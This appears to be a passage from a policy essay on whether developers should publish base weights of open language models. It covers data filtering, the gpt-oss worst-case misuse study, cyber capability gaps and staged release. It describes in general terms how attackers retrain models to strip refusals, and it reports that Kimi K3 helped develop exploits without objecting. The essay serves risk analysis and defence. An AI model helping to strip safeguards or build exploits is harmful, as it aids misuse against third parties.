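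GRAM still requires someone to decide which text belongs to which subject, and Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Hacking is the most likely example, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, and a model learns that skill from ordinary code. A filter could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but a good programmer can work out many of those. Removing all code would make the model useless for programming, one of the main things people pay for. O'Brien thinks separating offensive hacking from ordinary software work may prove difficult, though he says he once expected the same of biology.

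A capable model might also rederive what the filter removed. One reader of O'Brien's posts pointed out that general physics and chemistry, news reports and fiction contain scattered traces of the missing knowledge, which a model good enough at reasoning could put together. Preventing this would mean removing the general knowledge as well, or weakening the reasoning that makes the model useful. The reader conceded that the language models of 2025 were poor at this kind of invention. None of the filtering experiments tested whether a model could rederive the knowledge, because their models were too small to reason well.

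The objection is stronger for principles than for details. Reasoning may tell a model which approach ought to work, but many facts in experimental biology, such as which cells a virus will grow in, come from trying things in a laboratory. A filtered model would have to find those facts in a document or help someone rediscover them. Both become easier as models get better at searching and planning. O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve.

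## Publishing base weights

Data filtering affects a base model and every model trained from it, while refusal training affects only the finished chat model. A developer who publishes both models therefore releases one that usually refuses harmful requests and one that may refuse far less often. The danger added by publishing the base model depends on how much protection the chat model's refusals provide once anyone can change its weights.

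The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that open releases should be judged by their marginal risk. Marginal risk is how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with what people can already use, such as closed models or other technologies. The comparison matters because nobody can recall published weights or make every user install a safer version. For a base model, the closest alternative is usually the chat version of the same model.

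### What base weights add to chat weights

The argument that publishing base weights adds little risk rests on how easily safeguards can be removed from open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) divides potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources like those of a model developer. It notes that a single capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. An ordinary user can then download a helpful-only model that answers dependably, which for most purposes is more useful than a base model that drifts off topic.

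However, a base model spares an attacker the work of removing safeguards, which can also make a model's answers worse. Most of the helpful-only models that Dombrowski and colleagues made wrote worse answers than the originals. A base model may also be good enough as it is to write a short piece of propaganda. And because a base model comes without refusal training from its developer, a business that builds a product on one may unintentionally release something unsafe.

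A simple formula shows when each argument applies. Let $c_s$ be an attacker's cost of getting a usable model from the chat weights, and $c_b$ the cost of getting one from the base weights. If the developer publishes only the chat model, the attacker pays $c_s$. If both are available, the attacker pays whichever cost is lower, so the base release saves

$$\max(0,\; c_s - c_b).$$

The costs in this table are imaginary hours of skilled work.

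| Situation | From chat weights | From base weights | Saved by the base release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has already published a stripped chat model | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Weak safeguards, not yet stripped | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| A task that the base model can do untrained | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Safeguards that resist removal | 500 | 20 | 480 |

Only the last row shows a large saving. If developers learned to build refusals or unlearning that withstood further training, publishing the base version would let people bypass these safeguards, because the base version never had them. A base release therefore adds the most risk when the chat model's safeguards are hard to remove.

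Current safeguards are far from that point. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing new defences often claim resistance to thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences have withstood only several hundred training steps in other researchers' tests. They also doubt that withstanding thousands of steps would be a serious barrier, since that much training may cost only tens of dollars.

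The formula leaves out the quality of the resulting model. Developers now spend a lot of compute on later training in reasoning and tool use, and an attacker who started from the base weights would have to reproduce that training or do without it. The chat weights are therefore more valuable for long technical tasks. The added risk from publishing base weights is probably small at present, except for simple writing tasks, but it would grow if safeguards improved.

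### What researchers and developers gain

Most of the claimed benefits of open weights don't require a base model. Tse and colleagues list outside scrutiny, use on private data without an internet connection, cheaper development, and more widely shared power over the technology. A chat model with open weights offers nearly all of these.

Research on what tuning changes often depends on published base weights. Lin, Qi, Du and their colleagues all compared a model's base and tuned versions, which they could do only because the developers had published both. Without base weights, outsiders would have little direct evidence on whether safety tuning removes knowledge or only suppresses it.

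Publishing a base version also lets other developers choose their own instruction and safety data. The resulting assistants can be safer or more dangerous, as happened with Tulu 3 and Hermes 3, both built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

Some researchers want a model without an assistant's personality. VentureBeat (2025) reports that these researchers value base models for their more varied output and for what they reveal about how a model stores patterns from its training text. This benefit shrinks as developers add instruction data to pretraining. Publishing base weights also doesn't make a model fully open. As Tse and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can repeat a training run without the data and code, and nobody can tell from the weights alone where a base model learned to refuse.

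### What the major developers publish

Nearly all large developers of open-weight models have published base versions. The table gives recent examples. Its last column draws on Bowen and colleagues' survey from early 2025 for Meta and DeepSeek, and on Casper and colleagues' survey, which ran to October 2025, for Alibaba, Google and OpenAI.

| Developer | Base version | Safety work described in the developer's documents |
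|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published for Llama 4 (2025) | For Llama 3.1, one sentence on weapons-related tests, with no indication of which version Meta tested |
| Mistral | Published for Ministral 3 (2025) | Covered by neither survey |
| DeepSeek | Published for V3 (2024) and V3.1 (2025) | For V3, no safety evaluation |
| Alibaba | Published for Qwen3.5 9B (2026), but not for Qwen3 32B (2025) | For Qwen3, one to three sentences on safer training data |
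| Moonshot AI | Published for Kimi K2 (2025) | Covered by neither survey |
| Google | Published for Gemma 3 (2025) | For Gemma 3, one to three sentences on safer training data |
| OpenAI | Not published for gpt-oss (2025) | A paragraph on safer training data and a separate paper on worst-case misuse |

Alibaba published the base version of one listed model and withheld that of the other, so these examples don't establish what each company does with every release. Mistral has announced that it will publish the weights of its next large model, Mistral Large 4, on 27 October 2026. Google and OpenAI don't publish the weights of any version of their strongest models.

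None of the entries clearly describes a test of hazardous knowledge in a base model. Meta's toxicity rates for the pretrained Llama 2 models don't measure hazardous knowledge.

Developers of chat models also reported little about their safety work. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025. Six families' documents mentioned safer training data, and only gpt-oss's reported tests of what an attacker could turn the model into. None mentioned a staged release or training designed to make safeguards hard to remove. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may do such work without describing it. Some developers published separate filtering models that screen requests and answers, but anyone running the weights can switch those filters off.

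### The gpt-oss release

OpenAI's gpt-oss release is the best-documented case of a developer withholding a base version. In August 2025, the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI had already trained both in reasoning, tool use and refusal.

Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. They assumed a skilled attacker who had specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. As this attacker, they made a version that almost never refused requests, then tried to make versions as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

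OpenAI compared the retrained versions of gpt-oss with its closed o3 model and with open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. If the retrained versions did no better than o3, they were probably below High too.

| Area | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Other findings |
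|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Usually the best of the open models, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking | Worse on every test that separated the models | No significant gain from the extra training |

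In biology, part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing. Removing refusals could not improve the hacking results, because gpt-oss had not refused any of the hacking tests. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' capabilities in biology but would not advance them significantly. OpenAI also asked outside experts to review the method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

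The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because those models received no equivalent training. A more basic problem is that the standard of comparison changed during the study. R1 was the main competitor until Alibaba and Moonshot released stronger models, which OpenAI found had caught up with the retrained gpt-oss on biology. The same model would have looked like a bigger advance a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues recognise that a series of companies could each add only a little to the risk while together making open models very dangerous, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

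OpenAI tested no base version, but releasing one would probably have added little to the risks that the study measured. All the retrained versions started from the finished model and kept its skill in reasoning and tool use, which an attacker with only the base weights would have had to supply. One uncertainty is that Wallace and colleagues did not try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and a base version might be a better starting point for that.

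Less than two weeks after the release, an outside researcher, Jack Morris, published a retrained copy of the smaller model that continued ordinary text much as a base model does. Critics disputed whether it should be called a base model. According to VentureBeat, Morris replied that he had recovered only the base model's pattern of predictions, "with some error", and not its original weights. The copy still sometimes behaved like a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation.

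It was not strictly a base model, because it had learned to be an assistant before its further training. This matters a great deal to scientists studying what pretraining alone produces, since any result might come from the earlier tuning, but much less to someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse. Withholding the base version of gpt-oss therefore probably hindered researchers more than attackers.

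### How far open models trail closed ones

Base weights may allow little more misuse than chat weights but considerably more than closed models. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block accounts and withdraw the model. An open model of the same ability lacks these controls, whether it is the base or chat version. The risk added by an open release therefore depends partly on the gap in ability between open and closed models.

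In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking and other cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap in general ability at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. Casper and colleagues put it at six to twelve months, but the estimates they cite date from 2024 and 2025.

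A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability, and the gap is larger the faster closed models improve. If closed models went from 30% to 70% on a hypothetical test in six months, an open model six months behind would score 40 points lower. AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open model from Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model outperformed GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks.

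In the same tests, Kimi K3 helped develop software exploits without objecting. Publishing a base version would add almost no risk for requests like these, because the released model already lacked effective refusals.

The months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent give defenders time to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that this gap is shrinking. Publishing a base version with the chat version doesn't change the gap, but publishing it earlier, while the developer is still working on the chat model, could shorten it further.

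OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss came from comparing it with o3 and with the open models of August 2025. Because the gap is shrinking, that result can't show that a base or chat release in late 2026 would be equally harmless.

### Rules and government tests

Most rules and official recommendations treat open weights as a single category. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them at that stage. The advice applied to widely available weights in general and proposed no separate restriction on base checkpoints.

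The European Union's AI Act leaves many details on general-purpose models to a Code of Practice. The second draft of the Code called for a report comparing each model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". Bowen and colleagues welcomed this wording but warned that later drafts might not keep it. In their summary of the Code, Tse and colleagues list evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity as duties for open models that pose a systemic risk. They don't list that comparison, so the draft wording is weak evidence of what the Code now requires.

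Even under the draft wording, a developer could choose which version to test. It could give a base model bare questions, see the model drift off topic, and report a low risk. Testing a helpful-only model would be more informative.

According to Tse and colleagues, people who retrain a published model become its legal provider under the Code if they significantly change its generality, its capabilities or the systemic risk it poses. Turning a powerful base model into an unrestricted assistant might qualify, although the person doing it could argue that the model already had those capabilities. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

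California nearly adopted a broader duty in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor versions derived from them posed unreasonable risks of critical harm. Bowen and colleagues note that it did not explicitly require developers to report tests with and without safeguards. In China, a national standards committee recommends that developers and open-source communities set rules together, inform users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. A list of prohibited uses can guide honest users, but developers cannot monitor what people do with downloaded weights.

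Government testers have so far focused mostly on models in the form people would use. The two institutes examined Kimi K3's safeguards, so they were testing an assistant, not a base model. AISI's cyber tasks also require a model to work through simulated networks, which a base model could hardly do without further training.

None of these provisions or tests singles out base checkpoints. If developers have to test only the chat model as released, they could publish a base version without testing it. The omission would matter little if they had to test the most dangerous version someone could make from the published weights, since that test would cover much of the base version's risk.

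After a model's release, hosting sites are among the few places where anyone can still intervene. Hugging Face, the largest of these, can remove a model that breaks its rules. But Casper and colleagues point out that hosting sites struggle to find such models among the huge number that users upload. Tse and colleagues add that the original use restrictions often disappear when people upload modified copies.

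### Testing the least restricted version

One proposal, which fits Bowen and colleagues' argument, is to base the release decision on the most dangerous version an attacker could plausibly make, however well the released version refuses. Tse and colleagues would also set a lower limit on measured capability for open models than for closed ones, because the developer loses control over who uses an open model.

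This approach would settle most questions about base weights. If the strongest retrained version is harmless, the base version should be harmless too. If the retrained version is dangerous and the safeguards are easy to remove, the developer should publish neither the base weights nor the chat weights. The base weights need a separate decision only if they are unsafe to publish but the chat model's safeguards are durable enough to make its weights safe.

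Cost is a serious objection. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, and few universities or small companies could afford to imitate one. Tse and colleagues therefore propose matching the tests to the model's capability, with the most intensive tests for open models that exceed the best closed ones and much simpler checks for weaker models. This would spare most small developers the expense, but they would still need some testing to be sure how capable their models are.

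It's also hard to know when to stop testing. Casper and colleagues report that results depend heavily on the training settings and data, and that a safeguard may resist one kind of modification and fail against another. There is no standard set of tests. Testers can only show what they managed to draw out, and a better-equipped attacker might draw out more, so Tse and colleagues go too far in saying that these tests give a tighter upper bound on the worst a model could do. The tests still give a much better estimate than counting refusals.

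Publishing the results could help attackers choose a model. Bowen and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to approved government bodies and only summary results to the public. Outside scientists would then have to trust the officials' judgement, which would reduce the scrutiny that openness is meant to provide.

### Staged release

A developer can also widen access in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, did something similar with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.AI co-wrote, and it includes no evidence that the delay prevented harm.

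A developer could stage the release of base weights by publishing the chat version first and giving the base version only to approved researchers, who need it most. If no serious misuse appeared after some months, the developer could then publish the base version.

Holding back the base version protects very little if attackers can strip the chat model's safeguards within days, as the gpt-oss case suggests. Approval also tends to favour researchers at well-known institutions, while one of the main arguments for open weights is that they help people elsewhere. The last step is irreversible, so a risk that appears a year later comes too late to affect the decision.

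Casper and colleagues discuss technical options between a private service and full release. A developer could keep part of the network on its own servers, tie the model to particular hardware, or publish it in encrypted form. The first option is slow, because the two parts must communicate for every token, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Current encryption methods can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while even small chat models now have billions. These options would also defeat much of the purpose of a base release, since researchers want to examine and retrain the whole network.

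### Filtering before release

Only one proposal, filtering the pretraining data, makes the base version itself less dangerous. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well when it targets narrow topics. Several of them, including Casper and O'Brien, also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, one of the main studies in favour of filtering.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After both models were similarly trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests as its general ability would predict.

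This result is weak evidence about filtering in general, because a model may learn a fact almost as well from half the documents, and the two models could differ in many other ways. But it does show that when a model card says the developer "filtered" or reduced certain data, that does not guarantee the model has less knowledge of the subject. The developer has to test the trained model. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run, and would then have to train the model again.

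Filtering also makes base models less useful to the people they are released for. A biologist building a specialised assistant would start from a model that lacked part of the subject, and might have to train it on the missing material. A filtered model can still use hazardous text that a search engine supplies, and the developer of an open model can't monitor those searches.
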